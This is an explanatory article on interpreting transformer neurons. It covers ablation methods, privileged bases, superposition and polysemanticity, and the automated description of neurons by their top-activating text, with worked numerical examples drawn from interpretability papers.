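# How neuron activations in transformers are interpreted, and what ablating a neuron can show

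## What is a neuron in a transformer, and what does it mean to ablate one?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models and many image models. As it processes text, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Researchers call some of these values neuron activations, by loose analogy with nerve cells. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the activations exactly, but it is much harder to tell what they mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this question as they try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

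Ablation, a standard tool in the field, means replacing a neuron's activation with another value, running the rest of the model, and checking how the output changes. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe an example from computer vision: setting a single "snow" unit to zero lowered a scene classifier's accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. Interpreting such a result takes more care in a transformer, partly because papers use the word "neuron" for several different quantities, and partly because the replacement value can be chosen in different ways.

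### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector called an embedding, which has anywhere from several hundred to tens of thousands of entries. The embedding starts a running total, and each later layer computes a vector from that total and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Each token position has its own total. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing of its own.

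A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at every position by a matrix of learned weights to get a value vector. It then computes how much weight the current position should give to itself and to each earlier position, and averages the value vectors with those weights. Finally, it multiplies the average by another matrix, the output projection, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward networks, transform the stream at each position separately and add the result at that same position. They hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel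 and Pfister, 2026).

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with a contribution from every head and every MLP layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. However, the model rescales the vector to a standard size before each layer and again before the unembedding. The scale factor depends on the whole vector, so the contributions add up exactly only if we hold that factor fixed.

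### What an MLP neuron computes

A neuron in the textbook sense takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. Feucht and Bau give an example with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 on the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a sum of 0.666. They use ReLU as the nonlinear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same example has a weighted sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0.

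An MLP layer in a transformer has thousands of these, typically four for every entry of the residual stream. Neuron *i* has a vector of read weights, rᵢ, and (ignoring bias terms) its activation is

aᵢ = σ(rᵢ · x)

Here x is the rescaled residual stream at one position, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and σ is the nonlinearity. The layer also holds a write vector wᵢ for each neuron, with as many entries as the stream has. The layer's output is

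MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

A neuron's write vector does not change after training. Whatever the text, the neuron can only add that vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream.

Many current models use a more elaborate neuron. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with SwiGLU, a gated version that has two sets of read weights and therefore takes two linear readings of the same stream: a gate, g, and an input, u. The activation is

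a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is a smoothed ReLU. Its output is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is strongly negative. With g = 2, the activation is 1.76 when u = 1 and −1.76 when u = −1. With g = −2 and u = 1, it is only −0.24, because the gate value, SiLU(−2), is close to zero.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that strong activations in this design can have either sign, so the same neuron adds its write vector on some inputs and subtracts it on others, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add. They also point out that reversing the signs of both the input weights that compute u and the write vector changes the sign of every activation of that neuron but not the model's behavior. The difference between +1.76 and −1.76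 can therefore be interpreted only together with the write vector.

### Three quantities that share a name

"Neuron" in current work on language models usually means an MLP hidden unit after its nonlinearity. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), for example, defines a neuron as one coordinate of the MLP's activation vector. Usage has never been uniform, though. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply the word to a single dimension of any component's output. Under their definition, a layer's output in BERT base, an early transformer, has 768 neurons, and an attention head's output has 64. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for values that have passed through an element-wise nonlinearity and call everything else a "unit" or a "dimension".

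The broad usage includes two other quantities that matter for ablation. One is the attention neuron, a single coordinate of the averaged value vector inside a head, before the output projection. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ran their experiments on attention neurons in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. As Knittel and Pfister note, an attention neuron's value, like an MLP neuron's, multiplies a fixed vector, in this case a column of the output projection, and the result is added to the residual stream. But the attention neuron's value draws on many token positions, and no nonlinearity acts on it.

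The other quantity is a coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 400th entry of the running total. It has no read weights or write vector. Every layer can add to it, and every later layer can take it as input.

Even the qualified terms can mean different things in different papers. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026), "attention neurons" are rows or columns of the attention layer's weight matrices, including those that produce the queries and keys from which a head computes its attention weights.

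### When a coordinate is more than an arbitrary axis

These differences matter because some parts of a transformer have a symmetry, meaning that one can replace their coordinates with entirely different ones without changing anything the model does. A number that depends on the choice of coordinates there can hardly have a meaning of its own.

Take a toy network in which one matrix, W₁, produces two numbers and a second matrix, W₂, takes them as input. Suppose that on some input the two numbers are (1, 2). Now rotate them by about 53 degrees: the new first number is 0.6 times the old first minus 0.8 times the old second, and the new second number is 0.8 times the old first plus 0.6 times the old second. That turns (1, 2) into (−1, 2). One can build this rotation, R, into the first matrix and the opposite rotation into the second:

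W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x

The two rotations cancel, so the network gives the same output as before on every input, even though the first coordinate has changed from 1 to −1. Neither value is more real than the other, so any account of what the first coordinate detects reflects an arbitrary choice of axes.

The trick fails if there is a ReLU between the two matrices. In the original network, (1, 2) passes through the ReLU unchanged. In the rotated network, the ReLU receives (−1, 2) and returns (0, 2), which the opposite rotation turns into (1.6, 1.2). The original W₂ then acts on (1.6, 1.2) instead of (1, 2), so in general the output changes. Because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, the coordinate directions differ from all other directions in the space. Researchers call a set of coordinates that the architecture makes special in this way a privileged basis.

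MLP hidden units have a privileged basis, which matters in practice when engineers compress models. *PrismQuant* (2026), a method for storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, applies rotations at several points in the network. It absorbs the rotation of the residual stream entirely into the neighbouring weights. It can't do this at the hidden units of a gated MLP, because "a rotation cannot be moved through the element-wise gate", so it has to carry out that rotation after the gate every time the model runs. One can still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its write vector, but these changes leave each neuron intact as a unit.

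A privileged basis does not ensure that single neurons have clear meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether neurons have such meanings. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One possible cause may be superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions.

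Individual attention neurons are not privileged directions. Between the value vectors and the output projection, a head only takes a weighted average over positions, so rotating all the value vectors in the same way rotates the average too, and the output projection can undo the rotation. PrismQuant uses this, and so does *PrefixQuant* (2024), a related compression method. The rotation has to stay within a single head, because different heads average with different weights. It therefore makes sense to ask what a 64-dimensional head carries as a whole, but the architecture makes its 17th coordinate no more special than any other direction in that head. Pochinkov and colleagues chose attention neurons because no activation function favours positive values there, which makes the distributions of activations easier to analyse, but without an activation function there is also no architectural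 reason to study these neurons one at a time.

The residual stream has no privileged basis either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that in an idealised class of networks, any invertible change of the stream's coordinates, not only a rotation, yields an equivalent network. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested rotation on a trained transformer whose normalisation step they had modified so that rotation would not affect it. They rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and the model's prediction error, initially about 3.02 nats, barely changed.

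But in trained models, a few residual coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues tried to explain why. In their 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. They ruled out the normalisation step, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each parameter separately and so depends on the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) supports this explanation. When its experiments rotated the coordinates of a training problem, plain gradient descent reached the same solution up to rounding error, but the matrix that Adam fitted changed by about a third of its size. An extreme residual coordinate can therefore be a by-product of training. The model does not seem to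 need it, since transformers that Elhage and colleagues trained with random rotations built into the residual stream performed as well as the ordinary one.

### Overwriting an activation

To measure an ablation, an experimenter runs the model twice on the same input, once as it is and once with the activation overwritten and everything downstream recomputed. The result is a difference between the two runs. Ferrando and colleagues write it, in slightly different symbols, as

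effect = diff( f(x), f(x | do(a = ã)) )

where f(x) is the model's output on input x, ã is the value written in, and diff is whatever measure the experimenter picks, such as the change in a logit or a probability. The word "ablation" suggests removal, but as they remark, activations "are not actually ablated, but rather replaced". Some number always has to go into the slot. There are four common choices.

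- In zero ablation, the experimenter writes in 0.
- In mean ablation, the experimenter writes in the neuron's average activation over a dataset.
- In resample ablation, the experimenter writes in the activation that the neuron takes on some other input, usually a randomly drawn one.
- In patching, the experimenter writes in the activation that the neuron takes on one deliberately chosen other input, often one that differs from the original in a single respect.

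Researchers have also replaced a neuron's activation with its most common value (peak ablation) or with the constant that harms performance least (optimal ablation). The names for these methods overlap. For example, Ferrando and colleagues count resampling as a form of patching.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of inputs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". A hypothetical gated neuron has an activation of 3 on "The parents", and each unit of its activation raises the logit of "are" by 0.5 relative to that of "is". On a dataset of four texts, its activations are 3, −1 (on "The parent"), 0 and 2, so its mean activation is 1.

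| Run on "The parents" | Value written in | Neuron's contribution to "are" over "is" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | (3, as computed) | 1.5 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Resample ablation, if the draw gives 2 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Patching from "The parent" | −1 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The neuron and the text are the same in every row, but the effect ranges from half a unit to two units because each row compares the model with a different alternative. A different dataset would change the mean, and a different draw would change the resampled value.

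A neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so the experimenter also has to choose which positions to ablate. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two separate ablation targets. Pochinkov and colleagues fix a neuron at one constant for all inputs in their zero, mean and peak ablations.

The table includes only the neuron's direct contribution to the logits. In a real ablation, every later layer receives the altered residual stream, so the measured change also includes any effects through those layers.

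## Why is a single neuron's activation hard to interpret?

Many neurons activate strongly for more than one kind of input, so they can't be interpreted as detectors of a single thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a 2017 article in which Olah and colleagues showed a neuron in an image model that responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. An observer can't tell from a high activation of this neuron whether the picture contains an animal or a car. If ablating the neuron made the model worse at recognising cars, that wouldn't show that the neuron responds only to cars.

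Few neurons in language models seem to fit a short description. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, cites work in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, though some of the failures may come from poor explanations rather than from neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

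Chan's main point is that researchers often conflate polysemanticity with superposition. Polysemanticity, the response of one neuron to several unrelated features, is an observation. Superposition, the storing of more features than dimensions, is one hypothesis about its cause, and it could be wrong even if the observation is correct.

### Storing more features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can store extra features at all. They used synthetic data, for which they knew the features in advance. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero (absent) with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze the n features into a smaller number of hidden coordinates, m, and then reconstruct them:

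h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The model stores feature *i* along the direction wᵢ, which is column *i* of the matrix W. It reconstructs the feature by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ, adding a bias and applying the ReLU. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two hidden coordinates, the number of features the model stored depended on how rare they were. When every feature was always present, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the model stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had coordinates.

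The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference between features. If only feature *i* is present, at strength 1, the readout for another feature *j* receives wᵢ · wⱼ. The ReLU turns a negative value into zero, so only a positive value produces a false signal. The model can therefore use overlapping directions as long as the overlaps are mostly negative and features seldom occur together.

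Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case, in which two independent features share one coordinate with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The reconstruction fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the model instead stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other, the error is p. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. For features that occur 5 percent of the time, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

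A space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for far more of these than they have dimensions.

### Three features on two coordinates

A slightly larger case shows what superposition does to individual neurons. Shi and colleagues use it as an example, and Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in trained toy models. Three features share two coordinates, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

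w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose only feature 2 is present, at strength 1. The coordinates are then −0.5 and 0.866. Their dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0, which are the original feature strengths. The same calculation recovers any feature exactly, at any strength, as long as it is the only one present.

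Two features that are active at once interfere with each other. When features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the coordinates are 0.5 and 0.866, and the readouts for the three features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If feature 1 stays at strength 1 and feature 2 drops to half strength, the readouts are 0.75, 0 and 0, so feature 2 is missed even though it is active. If all three features are equally strong, both coordinates are zero, and no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

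Someone studying a single neuron would look at only the first coordinate. A value of 0.5 could mean that feature 1 is present at half strength, or that features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength. A value of −0.5 could mean that feature 2 or feature 3 is present at full strength, or that both are present at half strength. Even an exact value therefore doesn't determine which features are present.

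Zero ablation gives these readouts for features 1, 2 and 3:

| Features present | No ablation | First coordinate set to 0 | Second coordinate set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |

Zeroing the first coordinate erases feature 1, so an experimenter who tested only that feature might call that coordinate the feature 1 neuron. But the ablation also weakens each of the other features to 0.75. Zeroing the second coordinate leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. On an input that contains only feature 2, this second ablation produces a readout of 0.25 for feature 3.

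In the bottom row, where features 1 and 2 are both present, zeroing the first coordinate *raises* the readout of feature 2 from 0.5 to 0.75, because that coordinate was carrying the interference from feature 1. The neuron therefore seems to suppress feature 2 on this input, even though it seems to support feature 2 when that feature is present alone.

The toy model applies no nonlinearity to its hidden coordinates, so they are not a privileged basis. Rotating all three directions by 90 degrees gives a model that works just as well, but in which zeroing the *second* coordinate erases feature 1.

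*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) offers a way to count how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

In the example, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper's toy model gives the most important features a whole dimension each and the least important none. Features in between share dimensions if their values have heavy enough tails, as the values of rare features often do.

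This shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what generalises from their toy models to real networks. As of November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Chan describes three other ways in which a neuron could come to look polysemantic.

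First, a model may have no more features than dimensions but store them in directions that don't line up with its neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a 45-degree rotation that places two features at (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). Both neurons respond to both features, but each feature can still be read out exactly because the directions are perpendicular. When both features are present, the readouts are 1 and 1.

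The nonlinearity in an MLP layer does give features some incentive to line up with neurons. Chan lists several reasons why they might not do so anyway. Training can settle on a solution that is good but not the best. A model may use one neuron for two features that tend to occur together. Or the computation may call for mixtures. To multiply two numbers, for instance, a network can use the identity

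xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and Chan trained a four-neuron network that learned roughly this method. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find a neuron that responds when either is large, and might call it polysemantic. The problem has only two dimensions, and there is no superposition in it. The neuron simply depends on x + y, which wasn't on the researcher's list of features.

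The second possibility is that features aren't directions. Chan points to an experiment in the Polytope Lens paper that scaled up the activations in one layer of an image model. Scaling doesn't change their direction, but the model's label for one picture changed from "cougar" to "fire screen". The effect might be smaller in a transformer, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. Chan still expects linear features to explain most of what networks do, because researchers have had a lot of success reading and steering models with directions.

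The third is composition without features, in which a network stores its training data in something like a lookup table. Mathematicians have constructed networks that extract individual binary digits from a number and use them to retrieve memorised labels. The neurons in these networks have no meaning that can be put into words. The networks often need weights that are probably too large or too small for ordinary training to produce, but Chan thinks a milder version could conceivably arise when a model has to memorise a lot of patternless data.

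Chan had no concrete example of any of the three in a real model, and thought superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity.

### Polysemanticity by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) propose accidents of training as another explanation for polysemantic neurons. Their toy model resembles that of Elhage and colleagues but has at least as many neurons as features, so no two features have to share a neuron. They also penalised the total size of the activations, which pushes each feature onto a single neuron.

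The weights start out random, so each feature begins with slightly more weight on one neuron than on the others. Training amplifies this lead until that neuron alone represents the feature. Two features can start with the same leading neuron. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so both features stay. With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, each pair shares a leading neuron with probability 1/m, and half of the pairs that share one have opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up polysemantic, meaning they represent more than one feature.

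*Incidental polysemanticity* compares trained models with a formula for the number of polysemantic neurons in a layer. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and the trained models followed it fairly closely. Eliminating this incidental polysemanticity by adding neurons would take roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

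The set-up makes accidental sharing of neurons more likely, though. Every training input contains exactly one feature, so two features on one neuron never interfere with each other. Real features sometimes occur together, and sharing a neuron then causes interference that training could reduce. The activation penalty is also uncommon in practice, although *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports the same effect when noise replaces it.

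A different toy model gives some support to the idea that a network's starting values affect how polysemantic its neurons become. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks with more neurons than the 512 features in their data became more or less polysemantic depending on their initial biases. The more polysemantic networks performed worse, so in this case polysemanticity was not an efficient way to fit features into a limited number of neurons.

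### What would tell the explanations apart

A list of what a neuron responds to can't show which of these explanations is correct, because all of them predict mixed responses. Ablating a single neuron is not much more informative. In the example with two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, zeroing either neuron when only the first feature is present reduces that feature's readout to 0.5 and changes the second's from 0 to plus or minus 0.5, depending on the neuron. This resembles the damage in the three-feature example, even though this model has no superposition.

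Inputs that contain several features are more informative than inputs that contain only one, because features interfere with each other when their directions overlap but not when they are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues define superposition as the case where feature directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. If someone recovers more features from a layer than it has dimensions, rotation alone can't explain how the layer represents them.

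Changing the number of neurons can also help test why neurons are polysemantic. If the cause is a shortage of neurons, polysemanticity should largely vanish once there are as many neurons as features, whereas if the cause is chance collisions between features, it should shrink only in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of neurons, and persist well past that point. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spread a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons, which reduced interference between features and improved accuracy on logic tasks. This fits the shortage explanation, but chance collisions would also become rarer with more neurons, so a decisive test would have to measure how polysemanticity declines after neurons outnumber features.

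This requires knowing the features, and nobody has a complete list of them for a real language model. Researchers estimate the features' directions instead, often with sparse autoencoders, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

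### One word or two concepts?

Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers count features. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers may be responding to one feature, the word "bank", rather than to two unrelated concepts.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that sharing a word made MLP activations more alike than sharing a meaning did. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from texts in which human annotators had marked the senses of many words. They then compared activations at the chosen word across four kinds of sentence pair: same word in the same sense, same word in different senses, different words with the same sense, and unrelated words. The result held in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors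 that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama 2 70B, for example, it averaged 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

To track the effect through a model, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the gap between these two middle conditions by the gap between the extremes:

R = (same word, other sense − other word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words)

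A positive R means that the word contributes more than its meaning does. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

Two occurrences of a word usually begin with the same embedding, so some overlap exists before any layer has run. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore calculated a baseline R from the embeddings alone. The first MLP layer exceeded this baseline in six of eight models, which they take as evidence that the effect isn't just inherited from the embeddings. This evidence is thin, because in GPT-2 the first layer's R is 0.735 against a baseline of 0.713, and by the second layer R has fallen to 0.629. It looks more as if word identity enters with the embedding and the layers gradually dilute it. The basic finding is better supported, since it also appeared in Wikipedia sentences in all three models they tried and had little to do with how common a word was.

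Ait Hou and Hwa then used ablation to check whether neurons that distinguish the senses of a word do a different job from those that don't. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for the two senses differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if they differed by less than half of one. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons in GPT-2 were sense-selective. They mean-ablated 142 neurons at a time in GPT-2, across all layers but only at the position of the ambiguous word. For 53 words, they measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well:

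| Neurons ablated | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Neurons selective for sense B clearly matter for sense B. The evidence for sense A is weaker, because ablating random neurons changed perplexity on those sentences by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from ablating selective ones, although in the opposite direction. A second measure fits the paper's interpretation better. GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense 73 percent of the time, and ablating selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as ablating the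 other groups, but in models of 12 to 13 billion it changed it only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word identity, an average of 10.4 percent of the flagged GPT-2 neurons across layers, and 6.5 percent in one middle layer, no longer counted as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. Most of the flagged neurons still counted as polysemantic, and the study does not establish whether superposition or something else explains them.

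### When neurons do specialise

Under some conditions, networks do form neurons with a single clear role. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studied small MLPs with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, trained on synthetic data. Each input was a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 clusters, and in each cluster a different entry determined the correct output. The training data didn't include cluster labels, so the network had to learn both to identify an input's cluster and to use the right entry.

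The experimenters counted a neuron as specialised if its read weights pointed almost entirely along the two directions that matter for one cluster. They counted a specialised neuron as monosemantic if more than half of its total squared activation came from that cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all clusters would get 4 percent from each. With ReLU, 16 percent of the neurons that contributed to the output were specialised, and about two thirds of these were monosemantic, which is about a tenth of all contributing neurons. With the gated SwiGLU design, 58 percent were specialised and 72 percent of these were monosemantic, which is about two fifths of all contributing neurons. When the experimenters randomised the directions of the weights, almost no neurons were specialised.

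Neurons with specialised weights did not always have specialised activations. With GELU, another smoothed version of ReLU, 78 percent of contributing neurons had specialised weights, but fewer than half of those were monosemantic.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that in a simplified ReLU network with very small initial weights, every neuron's weights turn towards a single cluster early in training, and that their random starting direction determines which one. The proof covers only the direction of the weights, not whether the neuron stays inactive on other clusters. The accidents Lecomte and colleagues describe also begin with random initial weights, but they leave one neuron with two features.

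These networks had more than 160 neurons for every cluster, yet 84 percent of the contributing ReLU neurons did not specialise. This suggests that spare neurons alone aren't enough to produce specialisation. It is hard to say what the percentages would be in a language model, because every input in the synthetic data belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a single word in a text can be a verb, part of a quotation and in French at once.

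## Can a neuron be described by the text that activates it?

The oldest way to interpret a neuron is to treat it as a detector, taking a high activation to mean that the input contains something one can name, such as snow or a day of the week. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the neuron most, and look for what these top-activating examples have in common. The method needs only recorded activations, so researchers can apply it to every neuron in a model.

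### From passages to a scored description

People can't read passages for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the GPT-2 work that Chan cited, used GPT-4 instead. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the interpretability startup Transluce, built on that work and described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. Its procedure has four steps.

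1. They run the model on chat conversations and web text, in passages of up to 95 tokens, and keep the passages with the highest peak activation. Because a gated neuron's activation can have either sign, they keep a separate set for the most negative values.
2. They show 10 to 20 of these passages to a language model, the explainer, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and have it write a short description. They repeat this 25 times per set.
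3. They give each description to a second language model, the simulator, along with new passages. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. They score each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations and keep the best one. The new passages include the neuron's 20 top examples from held-out text and 5 chosen at random.

One neuron in the last layer shows why it helps to generate many descriptions of the same neuron. The passages that activated it most strongly included a financial notice in capital letters, a Russian sentence about datasets and an Italian one about dark matter. The description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. Another description, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", scored 0.86.

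A neuron's positive and negative activations can also have related meanings. Choi and colleagues found a neuron that activated most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

Bills and colleagues got much lower scores. According to OpenAI's summary of their work, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. On 100 random Llama neurons, the Transluce descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The expert was a co-author, chosen for scoring best among four people, and could revise each description after seeing its score. But the expert wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the machine generated 25.

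These scores depend heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues had trained theirs on machine-written descriptions. When they prompted an ordinary language model instead, the average scores fell to 0.38 for machine-written descriptions and 0.34 for human-written ones. The machine-written descriptions still scored higher, but 0.61 isn't an absolute measure of how well anyone understands these neurons.

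### How a poor description can score well

A high correlation leaves room for large errors. Suppose a hypothetical neuron has these activations on a short sentence, and that the simulator works from the description "days of the week":

| Token | We | met | on | Tuesday | in | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

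The correlation is 0.88, even though the description misses one of the two words that activate the neuron. The problem is worse on top-activating passages, because they are mostly about whatever activates the neuron most. If this neuron's activation never exceeds 5 on cities, its top examples may not include a city.

The opposite error, a description that is too broad, is also hard to detect. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Scoring will reveal the error only if "2001" appears in the test passages. Bills and colleagues used just five top passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about half a percent. Choi and colleagues also use only five random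 passages, so their score has the same weakness.

They acknowledge that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's behaviour over its whole range, and report that the behaviours they wanted to explain sometimes depended on activations well below the top. This matters for ablation, which overwrites moderate activations as well as extreme ones. Human raters, too, have often judged explanations against top-activating inputs only, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Their method, which they applied to two vision models, estimates the fit across all inputs. It shows raters only the most informative inputs, which cuts the cost by a factor of about 30.

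### A concept that changes with the dataset

Top examples also depend on which text the researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set alone would have suggested a clear and different label.

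To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected top-ten lists from four datasets for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions in the same space, and added 29 lists of random sentences. Two people judged each list without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the lists from neurons, 82 percent of those from random directions and 14 percent of the lists of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

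The paper attributes the illusion mainly to two causes. First, the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one dataset to another. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the ten most extreme ones often resemble each other whether or not the direction encodes anything. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

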